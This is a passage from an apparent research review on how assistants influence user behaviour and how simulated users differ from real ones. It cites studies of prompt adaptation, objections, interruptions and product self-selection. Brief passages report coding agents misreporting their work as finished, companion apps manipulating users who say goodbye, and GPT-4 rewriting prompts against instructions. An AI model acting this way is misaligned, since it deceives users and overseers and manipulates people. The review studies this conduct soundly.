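The users' figure rose by about 0.004 per turn over the first ten turns, while GPT-4o's stayed level after its first reply. Only forms of "I" and "you" contributed significantly to the users' rise. GPT-4o uses "I" sparingly and "you" moderately often, and users moved towards that pattern.

This design separates the two speakers' behaviour better than a single similarity score would, but it doesn't match conversations by topic, so the random reply usually comes from a conversation about something else. The basic similarity was 0.055 in programming conversations and 0.018 in the large group that fitted none of the named topics. Chen and colleagues attribute the higher figure to topic.

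Topic is a less likely explanation for the growth, because the growth appeared mainly in the group without a named topic. But part of it may be unrelated to GPT-4o. Users wrote "I" less as their conversations went on, and strangers in 500 recorded telephone calls also said it less as they talked. Anyone who uses "I" less for ordinary reasons will become more like an assistant that rarely uses it. The growth is also uneven, with similarity rising in 50.2% of conversations. Some of the "users" may be programs, because the sample includes conversations from the period that Hicke and Tomlinson excluded because of its templated prompts.

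The two studies can both be right. Blevins's score measures the reaction to the latest reply, and a user who reacts equally strongly every time can still grow more similar to the assistant as the reactions add up. Results also differ between meaning and wording. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* (2026) covers 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong and reports that meaning converged in about 77% of cases, while wording diverged in about 57%. To find out whether GPT-4o causes the change in pronouns, researchers would have to alter its style partway through a conversation, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

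### Learning what a model can do

Prompt adaptation has better causal evidence, because one large experiment randomly assigned participants to different models. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, which ran in December 2023. Each of the 1,893 participants had 25 minutes to reproduce a target image as closely as possible, and had to submit at least ten prompts to an image model. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the top fifth. The model had no access to earlier prompts, so each prompt had to be self-contained.

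Without telling the participants, the researchers randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- DALL-E 2, an older image model from OpenAI
- DALL-E 3, its more capable successor, with an instruction to use the prompt as written
- DALL-E 3 with its normal setting, in which GPT-4 silently rewrites each prompt before the image model receives it

People given DALL-E 3 and the instruction wrote prompts 24% longer on average than people given DALL-E 2, and the gap widened over successive attempts. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so the added length seems to have been description rather than padding. Because people were randomly assigned a model, the 24% difference is an assistant effect on message length, as defined in the previous section.

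Jahani and colleagues then asked how much of DALL-E 3's better performance came from the model and how much from the prompts. Some months later they ran both groups' prompts through both models, made ten images per prompt with each, and measured how similar the images were to the target. The table shows the average gain in similarity over the DALL-E 2 group's prompts run on DALL-E 2.

| Prompts written by users of | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
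| --- | --- | --- |
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

Running the old prompts on the new model produced 51% of the total gain (0.0084). The other 49% came from replacing the old prompts with ones written by people who had been using the new model.

The even split depends on the order of the two steps, for the reason given in the previous section. If we change the prompts first, while still using DALL-E 2, image quality improves by only 0.0020, which is 12% of the total gain and statistically indistinguishable from zero. The switch of model then accounts for the other 88%. The longer prompts helped only when the model could use the extra detail. Counting the model change first is useful for someone who is upgrading a model and wants to know what they will lose if people keep writing as they did before. The percentages describe image quality, so the even split doesn't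 mean that half of what users write depends on the model. The total gain was modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

When GPT-4 automatically rewrote people's prompts, their lead over the DALL-E 2 group was 0.0069, 58% smaller than the 0.0164 lead without rewriting. GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning, which might improve a picture for someone with only a vague idea but hinders someone copying a specific image.

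GPT-4 also changed 59% of the prompts in the condition that was supposed to exclude rewriting, despite an instruction to leave them alone, though its changes there were usually lighter. The share of the gain attributed to the model therefore includes some help or harm from GPT-4's changes. If logs from such a system keep the rewritten prompts, words that GPT-4 added would appear to be the users' own.

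### Requests to text assistants

Newer image models have replaced both DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, and the experiment covered only one upgrade and one session. The evidence on text assistants comes mostly from logs, and some of it suggests that users' requests become less explicit rather than more detailed.

Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, taken from ChatGPT conversations that people chose to share publicly. Among prompts that asked for a task, the share that named the action, as in "translate this to English", fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. More people wrote fragments such as "to English" or pasted in material with no instruction. Polite expressions fell from 16.2% of requests to 10.9%.

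People may have been giving the model what it needed both here and in the image experiment, even though the two results seem opposite. DALL-E 3 could draw more of the details that people described, while a text assistant that can work out the task from the context saves people from having to name it. Better models can therefore lead to longer requests or shorter ones, depending on whether they are better at using detail or at guessing what the user has left out.

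The fall could have other causes. Far more people used ChatGPT in 2025 than in 2023, and Šekrst and Karlić note that they cannot separate a change in individual users from a change in who the users are. People may also have changed which conversations they share. Follow-up messages, which often leave the action unstated ("try again"), also made up more of the 2025 sample. But the share of messages naming the action fell in both groups, from 67.6% to 55.4% among first messages and from 59.2% to 43.6% among follow-ups. By Kitagawa's method, the larger share of follow-ups accounts for less than one point of the 14.9-point fall.

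These trends may be reversed among people with a professional or technical interest in prompting. Šekrst and Karlić saw this reversal in a preliminary sample of prompts from a Reddit community about prompt writing.

Trends also differ between products. Hicke and Tomlinson found that user messages per conversation and the complexity of those messages both rose about 1.5 times in Bing Copilot over their study period. In WildChat, conversations came to have slightly fewer messages, and users' English sentences got slightly shorter. These too are averages over changing populations, so they don't show that any one person learned to write differently.

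Studies that follow the same people suggest that much of the learning happens early. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* tracks the opening messages of 7,955 WildChat users and separates what they asked for from how they phrased it. People kept making new kinds of request but soon settled on a few ways of phrasing them. According to the fitted curves for regular users, someone who has had 20 conversations has made about 14 kinds of request using only three or four kinds of phrasing. Most of the variety in phrasing appeared within about the first five conversations, though people experimented again after moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

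Users also settled on different phrasing from one another. Those who wrote "please" in one of their first five conversations used it in 29% of later ones, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. This does not prove that the first conversations formed the habit, because polite people tend to be polite throughout. The study adjusts statistically for stable differences between users, but its data cannot establish causation.

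The image experiment may show more adaptation than ordinary use would, because its participants had a fixed target, a score to beat and money at stake, and had to try at least ten times. Someone who wants an email drafted can stop as soon as the result is good enough. But ten attempts in one afternoon can't show the habits that people form over months of using one assistant.

### Length, vocabulary and detail in logs

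For message length, prompt adaptation is probably a larger concern than users matching the length of the assistant's replies. Blevins and colleagues found that people significantly matched the length of the previous speaker's turn in only one of three collections of human conversations, so a wordy assistant will not necessarily get longer messages. But a model that makes good use of detail can lead people to write more. The 24% increase in the image experiment gives a rough idea of how much, and would raise an average of 150 words to 186. That is large enough to create a false difference between two groups of users, but far too small to explain a gap like the one between 150 and 418 words in Liu and colleagues' comparison of real and simulated users.

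Average message length is also a poor way to detect such effects. In the GPT-4o conversations that Chen and colleagues used, the mean user message was 324 tokens and the median was 18, because a few people pasted in very long texts. A small change in how often people paste documents would move the mean more than a 24% change in how much they type. An analyst comparing how people write to two assistants should report the median as well, and separate pasted text from typed text where possible.

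Accommodation suggests that the users of two assistants will differ in vocabulary, but probably not by much. The estimate of 6 points was for a word that one assistant uses five times as often as the other, and it assumed that none of the correlation came from topic or from the model's copying. Simulated users may respond more strongly. The models that took over a human speaker's turns had much the same task as a user simulator, and they usually reused more of the other speaker's words than people did. If simulators do the same, changing the assistant will affect their vocabulary more than real users', which would be an interaction of the kind described in the previous section.

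The level of detail in requests is harder to predict because it can rise or fall. A user who writes only "to English" may be careless, or may have learned that the assistant will understand. That message alone doesn't show which, but the user's earlier conversations might, if the user began with full instructions and shortened them as the assistant kept getting the task right.

Timing can also help to distinguish the two processes. Accommodation to a particular reply can only begin after that reply, and it should involve the words the reply used. Prompt adaptation carries over into later conversations, so it should appear even in opening messages and increase with experience of the product, at least at first. If new users of two assistants open their conversations in the same way but experienced users don't, prompt adaptation and the selective departure described in the previous section are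 both plausible causes. Following the same people from their first conversation onwards, and checking who leaves, would help to separate these two explanations.

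## How users object, correct, accept and leave

Users object, accept and leave in response to what the assistant has just done, so these behaviours should depend on the assistant more directly than vocabulary or message length does. Acceptance and departure are also harder to measure, since a log rarely shows why someone stopped writing.

### Objections to challenges and endorsements

In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Xindi Huang tested whether people object more when an assistant disagrees with them, and whether simulated users do the same. Huang searched WildChat for replies that explicitly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated as their own, leaving out replies from the middle of an argument. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, labelled each reply without seeing the user's next message. Huang then gave the same conversation history to a simulator and compared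 its next message with the real one. The main sample has 1,777 cases in which both the real and the simulated user replied (855 challenges and 922 endorsements).

Another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, classified each message without being told who wrote it. It counted a message as an objection if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the assistant had said, or insisted on their own position. Real users objected after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, objected after 27.1% of each.

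Huang summarises this difference as the stance gap:

stance gap = (simulated rate after challenges − simulated rate after endorsements) − (real rate after challenges − real rate after endorsements)

For Luna this gap is (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2), or about −12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −17 to −8. A negative gap means the simulator reacts less than people do to whether the assistant agrees. The subtraction removes any constant difference, so a simulator that always objected 10 points more often than people would have a gap of zero. The formula has the same form as the interaction defined earlier, with two kinds of reply in place of two assistants.

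Huang ran four other simulators, three of them on only about 200 conversations:

| Simulator | Real users, after challenge / endorsement | Simulator, after challenge / endorsement | Stance gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.5% / 8.2% | 27.1% / 27.1% | −12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19.7% / 7.9% | 33.8% / 25.6% | −4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 21.4% / 9.4% | 50.0% / 33.0% | +5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.2% / 9.4% | 43.4% / 23.6% | +8 |
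| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.2% / 9.4% | 13.5% / 7.1% | −5 |

Sol, Sonnet and Opus came closer than Luna to people's sensitivity to disagreement, but they objected far too often overall. Haiku objected somewhat less often than people did, and its sample was too small to show whether its sensitivity differed from people's or Luna's.

These differences matter when a simulator is used to predict the effect of a new assistant. In the earlier invented example, switching from assistant A to B raised real users' objections by 3 points. At the rates in the table, the Luna simulator would show no change, and the Opus simulator would show a rise of 5 points.

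Luna did react to the assistant, but mainly to whether the assistant was right. A language model judged whether the position taken in each reply was correct, and Huang split the objection rates accordingly:

| Assistant's reply | Real users | Luna |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Challenge, judged correct | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge, judged incorrect | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, judged correct | 7.2% | 16.2% |
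| Endorsement, judged incorrect | 12.2% | 58.1% |

In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, because an outside observer would never see anything cross the edge. The assistant agreed that the observer would never see a crossing. The real user then restated the argument, while Luna, a simulator playing the same user, explained why it was wrong. In 10 of 20 such conversations, Luna corrected the claim it was supposed to hold, which no real user did. A test with Luna would therefore overstate how often people catch an assistant's mistakes, especially when the assistant agrees with them.

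Showing Luna how real users had responded to similar challenges and endorsements brought its overall objection rate closer to theirs, but did not make it more sensitive to disagreement. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown restored the difference between challenges and endorsements, but mostly by stopping Luna from correcting its own position. It still objected to 52% of the challenges judged incorrect.

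Nobody randomised whether the assistant challenged or endorsed a user. Huang used different search procedures to find the two kinds of reply, which differ in topic, date and position in the conversation. In the largest batch from a single procedure, the stance gap was smaller (−8 points), and its interval just reached zero. The search also picked out unusually clear challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, real users objected after only 8–10%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from 2% to 22%.

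Another weakness is that language models assigned all the labels. In a public set of conversations where people had already marked disagreements, the judge found only about 45% of them. The results also depend heavily on how messages that begin with something like "I meant" are counted. Luna wrote this kind of message after 21.2% of challenges, compared with 5.7% for real users, and the judge did not count them as objections. Huang had a model reread some of these messages, and in about half of those the user was insisting on the original request. If between 30% and 50% of these messages count as objections, the stance gap shrinks to between −8 and −5 points, and if all of them count it becomes +3. It is fairly safe to conclude that people object more after a clear challenge, but much less certain how far Luna falls short of them.

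### Leaving as a response

The main sample also omits everyone who left. Huang therefore examined 300 randomly chosen cases in which either the real or the simulated user might not reply, and counted no reply as no objection. In this sample, real users objected after 14.0% of challenges and 6.7% of endorsements, while Luna objected after 23.8% and 33.3%. The stance gap widened to −17 points, partly because real users left slightly more often after a challenge than after an endorsement, while Luna did the opposite.

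A challenge that drives people away removes the objections they would have made, which is how departures can make an assistant's users look calmer than they were. For example, suppose that two assistants, A and B, each start with 500 patient users and 500 impatient ones. Patient users object in 10% of their messages and never leave. Impatient users object in 30% of theirs, and after each reply 10% of them leave A and 50% leave B. The objection rates among those who are still writing are:

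| User's message | With A | With B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the first reply | 19.5% | 16.7% |
| After the second reply | 19.0% | 14.0% |
| After the third reply | 18.4% | 12.2% |

B's users seem easier to please than A's only because most of the impatient ones have left. After the first reply, 23.5% of A's users object or leave, compared with 37.5% of B's. This combined measure overstates dissatisfaction, because many people leave when they have what they need. It is better to report objections and departures separately, along with how many users remain at each turn.

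There is some evidence that novices are more likely than other users to abandon difficult sessions with coding agents, which are assistants that edit files and run commands themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When sessions ran into trouble, 19% of those by apparent novices failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% of everyone else's. The late messages in difficult sessions will therefore come disproportionately from more skilled users. If one agent gets into trouble more often than another, its long sessions may contain more experts for that reason alone. The exact figures are uncertain because a model inferred expertise from the transcript, partly from whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user.

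Some abandoned sessions may never enter a dataset. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who agreed to publish their work with coding agents. A language model rated the sessions' success at an average of 73.2 on a 100-point scale. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if unrecorded, abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would be 65.9. If they made up 30%, it would be 51.2.

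An assistant can also respond to a user's goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports an audit of six companion apps, each of which received 200 farewell messages after a short chat. Two coders sorted the manipulative replies into six types, including replies suggesting that leaving would hurt the chatbot. GPT wrote the user's side, so the audit shows how apps respond to a goodbye but not whether people then stay. Still, the number of turns after a first goodbye depends on more than the user's wish to talk.

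### Corrections and interruptions in coding sessions

Coding sessions contain many more corrections than ordinary chats, and it is often clear what prompted them. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves a change to the project's permanent record (a commit) before the user is ready, and the user tells it off. If the agent had waited, the user would have had nothing to correct, so the recorded message makes no sense as a reply to an agent that waits.

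Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for what agents had done before developers objected. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained. In 38% of episodes the agent had broken an explicit instruction, in 27% it had misread what the developer wanted, and in 23% it had misreported its own work, for instance by claiming that a broken feature was finished. Faulty code accounted for 18%. (An episode can fall into more than one category.)

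Developers objected 0.132 times per message when using an agent inside a code editor, and 0.051 times per message when using one from the command line, where people type instructions in a text window. The agents and the tasks also differed, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, so the gap doesn't show that developers who prefer editors are harder to please. Developers may also fix small mistakes themselves, particularly in an editor, and these fixes don't appear in the conversation. A comparison of two products could therefore find fewer complaints about the one whose errors are easier to fix by hand.

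Baumann and colleagues report that users object in about 46% of their messages to Claude Code. This is nine times Tang and colleagues' command-line figure, even though more than two thirds of Tang and colleagues' command-line sessions came from an earlier release of SWE-chat. Differences in counting explain much of the gap. Baumann and colleagues count every message that corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports a failure. Tang and colleagues count episodes, which can extend over several messages, and they discarded nearly half of the episodes they first identified because they lacked evidence. Rates from different studies are therefore not a sound basis for comparing the users of two assistants.

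Interruptions, in which the user stops the agent while it is working, are easier to count because the software records them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with about 10 Claude Code sessions interrupted 5% of the agent's turns, while more experienced people interrupted about 9%. As people gained experience, they also let the agent act without asking permission for each step more often, from about 20% of sessions when they were new to over 40% by their 750th session.

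Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one before it happens, but someone who has switched off approvals has to interrupt the agent. So the interruption rate depends on permission settings as well as the quality of the agent's work, and two agents with different default settings would have different rates even if they made the same mistakes.

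Claude also sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by apparent reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, the user had received enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step personally, so these interruptions were not really complaints. Slowness and excess seem to prompt some interruptions, but the figures don't show how many a faster or more restrained agent would avoid.

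The evidence on whether an agent's questions prevent interruptions is also weak. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and people also interrupted more on complex tasks, so questions and interruptions will rise together in the logs even if each question prevents some interruptions. Baumann and colleagues found fewer questions than interruptions, with questions in about 3% of turns and interruptions in 3.5–5.2%. Their sample is limited to open-source developers who chose to publish their sessions, while Anthropic's covers a wider range of its customers.

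Fewer errors probably lead to fewer corrections. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But staff also gained four months of practice, and the kind of work they attempted may have changed. Tang and colleagues found that objections per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, though broken instructions and false progress reports made up a growing share of the remaining episodes.

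### Accepting good work and accepting persuasive work

A higher acceptance rate can mean that an assistant's work has improved, or that its mistakes have become harder to notice. Suppose that 40% of an assistant's answers are faulty, and that users accept 90% of the sound answers and 40% of the faulty ones, or 70% overall. If a new version halves the share of faulty answers, acceptance rises to 80%. If the new version is just as faulty but so convincing that users accept 65% of its faulty answers, acceptance also rises to 80%. To distinguish these cases, a researcher needs to know which answers were faulty. In the experiment with clarifying questions, the researchers knew because they had planted the errors, but logs rarely contain this information.

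The kind of decision an assistant asks for also affects how often people agree. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to take a step but reject 39% of the plans it presents. An agent that asks for many small permissions will have a much higher approval rate than one that mostly presents plans.

People seem to question an assistant less when it gives them something that looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) compared 1,209 conversations in which Claude produced a document, a program or a similar product with 8,621 in which it did not. When Claude made such a product, users were more likely to state their goal clearly (by 14.7 percentage points) and to specify a format (by 14.5). But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7) or question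 Claude's reasoning (3.1).

A polished appearance may have discouraged scrutiny, which would make this an example of persuasion. Anthropic also suggests that facts may matter less in these tasks, such as designing a web page, or that users may test the product outside the conversation. Running a program and finding that it works is a more thorough check than asking Claude to explain it, but only the request for an explanation appears in the log.

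In coding sessions, researchers can see whether the user kept the agent's code. Baumann and colleagues compared vibe-coding sessions, in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, with shared sessions, in which the agent and the user both contributed. Users committed 65.0% of the lines the agent wrote in vibe-coding sessions and 55.9% in shared ones. But an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 committed lines in the vibe-coded work, compared with 0.15 in the shared work.

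That is some evidence that users kept more because they inspected less, though the tasks may have differed and security is only one part of quality. The comparison is also slightly circular, because a session counts as vibe coding only if the user committed almost no lines of their own. Users objected to the agent's work at about the same rate in both kinds of session, so the vibe coders weren't simply accepting whatever they received.

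Simulated users can be too accepting, and common tests of simulators don't always penalise them for it. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged simulators in ten ways, including by telling the simulated user to approve work despite errors or missing requirements. Scoring methods from three earlier studies each detected only five or six of the ten faults, and the combined scores favoured the simulated users who approved broken work over the unmodified ones. A developer who chose a simulator by such a score could end up with one that hides the difference between good and bad agents.

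Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they reran 89 real coding sessions with new agents and simulated users. They told one agent to repeat the actions the original user had objected to, and another to avoid them. One simulator worked from a list of the original user's messages and the conditions for sending each. When the new agent departed from the recording, this simulator usually had no suitable message, so it accepted the work or told the agent to carry on. It gave at least one such passive reply in 96% of its sessions. With this simulator, the agent told to avoid those actions did better in 55.6% of comparisons, which is not significantly different from chance. With Kim and colleagues' own simulator, which tracks what the user wanted and why, that agent did better in 66.3%.

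Simulators can also both accept and object too often. In Huang's study, Luna acknowledged what the assistant had said in 26.0% of its messages after an endorsement, compared with 5.5% for real users. It also objected about three times as often as real users did. If these two errors cancelled out, an average "friendliness" score would not show either of them.

### Trials that assigned the assistant's style

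Two large trials randomly assigned people to assistants with different manners and followed them for four weeks. In one, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 981 people used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Participants got a text version, a voice version with a neutral, professional manner, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice version. The researchers also randomised whether people chose their own topics or received a personal or impersonal topic each day.

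People spent an average of 4.35 minutes a day with the text version, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Some of the gap between text and voice may come from the time it takes to speak and listen. The two voices are easier to compare, and people spent about 11% longer with the engaging one. The instruction to talk for five minutes probably reduced the differences between versions, so they might be larger when people choose how long to talk.

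The assistant's manner also affected what people talked about. People with the engaging voice made more small talk and asked fewer factual questions than those with the neutral voice, who asked more often for advice and explanations. According to a language model's ratings, people revealed more information and thoughts to the engaging voice but expressed their feelings about equally to both, so an assistant that sounds warmer does not necessarily get more emotional messages. People using text revealed more about themselves than either voice group.

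Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied warmth more precisely in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, to create five versions ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model joked, expressed emotions and showed an interest in the user as a friend might. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for conversations of 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. Half of the design covered emotional topics and half political ones, and some versions could remember earlier conversations.

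At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The relationship-seeking versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes on average than the relationship-avoiding ones. The averages partly hide a curve, since goodbyes were most common with moderately warm versions but rose again at the coldest extreme. Among people who said goodbye, 15.8% of those with the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions, so people may have said goodbye for different reasons.

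Participants' own reports changed more clearly. On 100-point scales, people who used relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended (by 6.0 points), relied on the model slightly more (2.7) and were slightly more comfortable sharing personal information (2.5). They did not find it more helpful (a difference of 0.2 points), and the month of conversations made no detectable difference to their emotional or social health. Memory had little effect on most outcomes, although participants noticed it.

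The effects also changed with time. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation, and their odds of saying goodbye were about half those of people who had used the assistant for a month. Kirk and colleagues did not randomise people between the one-session and month-long studies, so the second comparison is weaker than the first. But a single-session experiment could easily overestimate how much people enjoy a warm assistant and miss how attached they become. The trial can't show whether warmth makes people stay longer, because the researchers fixed how often people talked and roughly how long.

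### Ranking the evidence

The randomised experiments provide the strongest evidence that assistants affect user behaviour. They show that clarifying questions, together with the better-fitting answers that followed, can raise acceptance, and that an assistant's manner can change how long people talk, what they discuss and how they feel about stopping. The measured effects are mostly modest and come from paid participants doing prescribed tasks. None of these experiments measured how often people object or abandon a conversation in ordinary use.

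Huang's same-history comparison ranks next. It is strongest as a comparison of simulators with people, because both faced exactly the same replies, so a different assistant cannot explain the difference between them. It is weaker evidence about how a challenge affects real users. The people the assistant challenged may have been more argumentative, or held more contentious views, than those it agreed with. The 12-point difference in objections between these two groups is therefore observational, although it is the most direct estimate of how disagreement affects real users.

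The coding logs are all observational, so they are the weakest evidence for measuring an assistant's effect on users. But they record consequences that short experiments miss, such as whether people keep the work and how they supervise an agent after hundreds of sessions. Comparisons within one product are usually safer than comparisons between products, because the software and definitions stay the same. Even within one product, harder tasks may come with both worse replies and more demanding users.

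## Comparing the real users of different assistants

People choose their assistants, so the users in different products' logs are rarely comparable. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that WildChat's free chatbots, which required no OpenAI account, may have attracted technically minded people, people on low incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT and people who wanted explicit or forbidden text. These groups would probably write differently from the average ChatGPT customer even if both received the same replies.

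Users also choose between models within one product. Anthropic's March 2026 report on Claude found that paying users of its chat site, Claude.ai, used Opus, the company's most capable class of models, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. Differences between Opus conversations and the rest therefore partly reflect the mix of computing and educational tasks.

Usage also varies with the date. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report, personal conversations rise from about 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends.

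### How self-selection combines with the assistant effect

Let P be the people who chose assistant A and Q the people who chose assistant B. The difference between their logs splits in the same way as the raw gap:

M(Q,B) − M(P,A) = [M(P,B) − M(P,A)] + [M(Q,B) − M(P,B)]

The first bracket is the assistant effect on the people who chose A. The second is self-selection, the difference between the two groups when both use B. Neither log contains M(P,B), which is how A's users would behave with B.

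In the earlier invented example, A's users object to 8.6% of its replies and would object to 11.6% of B's. What the logs show depends on who chose B:

| People who chose B | Objection rate with B | Assistant effect (points) | Self-selection (points) | Observed difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar to A's users | 11.6% | +3.0 | 0 | +3.0 |
| More demanding | 14.6% | +3.0 | +3.0 | +6.0 |
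| More patient | 8.6% | +3.0 | −3.0 | 0 |

The two parts are likely to reinforce each other when people choose an assistant for the behaviour it encourages. Someone who wants a quick fact may pick a search product, and a direct answer with sources then gives them little reason to write again.

Differences between users and differences between assistants can cancel out when dissatisfied people move to a better assistant. In a survey of 237 users, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 11 of the 14 people who had switched to Claude as their main tool came from ChatGPT. If people who switch are fussier than people who stay, they may complain more about each mistake but encounter fewer mistakes. The two products' complaint rates could then be similar.

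### Five products in one collection

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, gathered conversations that users of five products had made public through links.

| Product | Conversations | Average turns | Average tokens per user message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 5.28 | 142 |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 4.92 | 185 |
| Claude | 946 | 4.49 | 139 |
| Grok | 14,415 | 3.69 | 179 |
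| Perplexity | 17,305 | 1.41 | 33 |

Perplexity is a search product, and 63.3% of its users' messages asked for information, compared with 34.2% of ChatGPT's. Yan and colleagues conclude that people match their requests to each product's perceived strengths, which is a plausible account of self-selection. But they also describe user behaviour as highly sensitive to each product's design, which implies that the assistant itself changes what users do. The data can't separate self-selection from the assistant's effect. The same person might look up facts with Perplexity and draft essays with ChatGPT, and would have written short messages for the facts and long ones for the essays whichever product they used.

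Users choose which conversations to share, which is another source of selection, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. People may share a Perplexity answer because it is useful and a ChatGPT conversation because it became long and strange. Typical conversations also differ less in length than the averages do. The median was two turns for ChatGPT and Claude and one for the other three assistants, so a minority of very long conversations produces Gemini's average of almost five.

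ChatGPT users took an average of 1,580 seconds (26 minutes) to write back, and Grok users took 931 (16 minutes). How long an individual user took was almost uncorrelated with the length of the reply (0.034 for ChatGPT and 0.021 for Grok), even though longer replies take longer to read. Averages this long probably depend mostly on how often people left and came back later. The ChatGPT conversations also start earlier, in May 2023, and span four model upgrades, while the Grok conversations start in December 2024.

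Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, compared English conversations from ShareChat, excluding those with Claude, and WildChat. They used a language model to find messages in which users checked the assistant's answer, for instance by asking for a source, or challenged it. These made up 30.3% of relevant messages in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. Biswas and Lin sensibly treat the gap as a description of the two collections. They had to leave out answers that nobody replied to, so their figures miss users who doubted an answer and left without replying.

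In one of their results, when a reply included visible reasoning, ShareChat users leaned towards challenging it rather than checking it, while WildChat users leaned the other way. Visible reasoning may affect different people differently, or it may appear in different kinds of conversation in the two collections. Either way, a developer can't tell from either set of logs what would happen if an assistant began to show its reasoning.

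### Delegation to successive versions of Claude

Anthropic's reports on how people use Claude measure, among other things, how often users hand over a whole task with little discussion. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that such "directive" conversations rose from 27% of Claude.ai use around the start of 2025 to 39% in August. They suggest that this happened because better models needed fewer corrections, users had learned to trust Claude, or the user base had changed.

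The model that labelled the conversations had also changed. Directive conversations belong to a wider class that Anthropic calls automation, which rose from 41% to 49% over the period. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August conversations with the previous classifier, the figure was 45%, so up to half of that rise may come from the new classifier. Directive conversations still rose significantly, and did so across many occupations. A change in the mix of tasks is therefore a less likely explanation, but each occupation could still have gained new users.

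In the next edition, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) report that the directive share had fallen to 32% by November 2025. If better models caused the earlier rise, something else must have caused this fall. Appel and colleagues point to new features, including file creation and memory between conversations, which may have encouraged people to work with Claude more closely. Programming was also moving from Claude.ai to Claude Code, a shift that changes the chat logs even if nobody changes how they work.

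An influx of new users may not fully explain the original rise in the directive share. In February 2026, people who had joined at least six months earlier were 8.7 percentage points less likely to delegate whole tasks than newer users, according to The Decoder, a news site. With that gap, replacing every long-standing user with a new one would raise the directive share by 8.7 points, less than the 12-point rise. But the gap may have been larger in 2025. The gap also does not prove that experience makes people delegate less, because early adopters differ from later ones and people who disliked Claude have left.

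Hicke and Tomlinson followed individual Bing Copilot users and found that their messages became 6–10% more complex over the time each person used it. The change across the whole user population was about three times as large. People who joined later wrote differently from the start, so new arrivals caused most of the trend.

Anthropic has also compared Claude Code with its chat products. A classifier rated from 1 to 5 how much each user left to Claude's judgement, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more in Claude Code when they wanted the same kind of output. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in the chat products and one human prompt in Claude Code.

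Claude Code ran on Opus much more often, but the gap was still 0.26 points among sessions that used Sonnet, a cheaper class of models. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. That may be right, but someone who opens Claude Code to produce a blog post has probably already decided to let it do the writing. The 0.26-point gap therefore reflects both the product's effect and people's reasons for choosing it.

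### People who use two assistants

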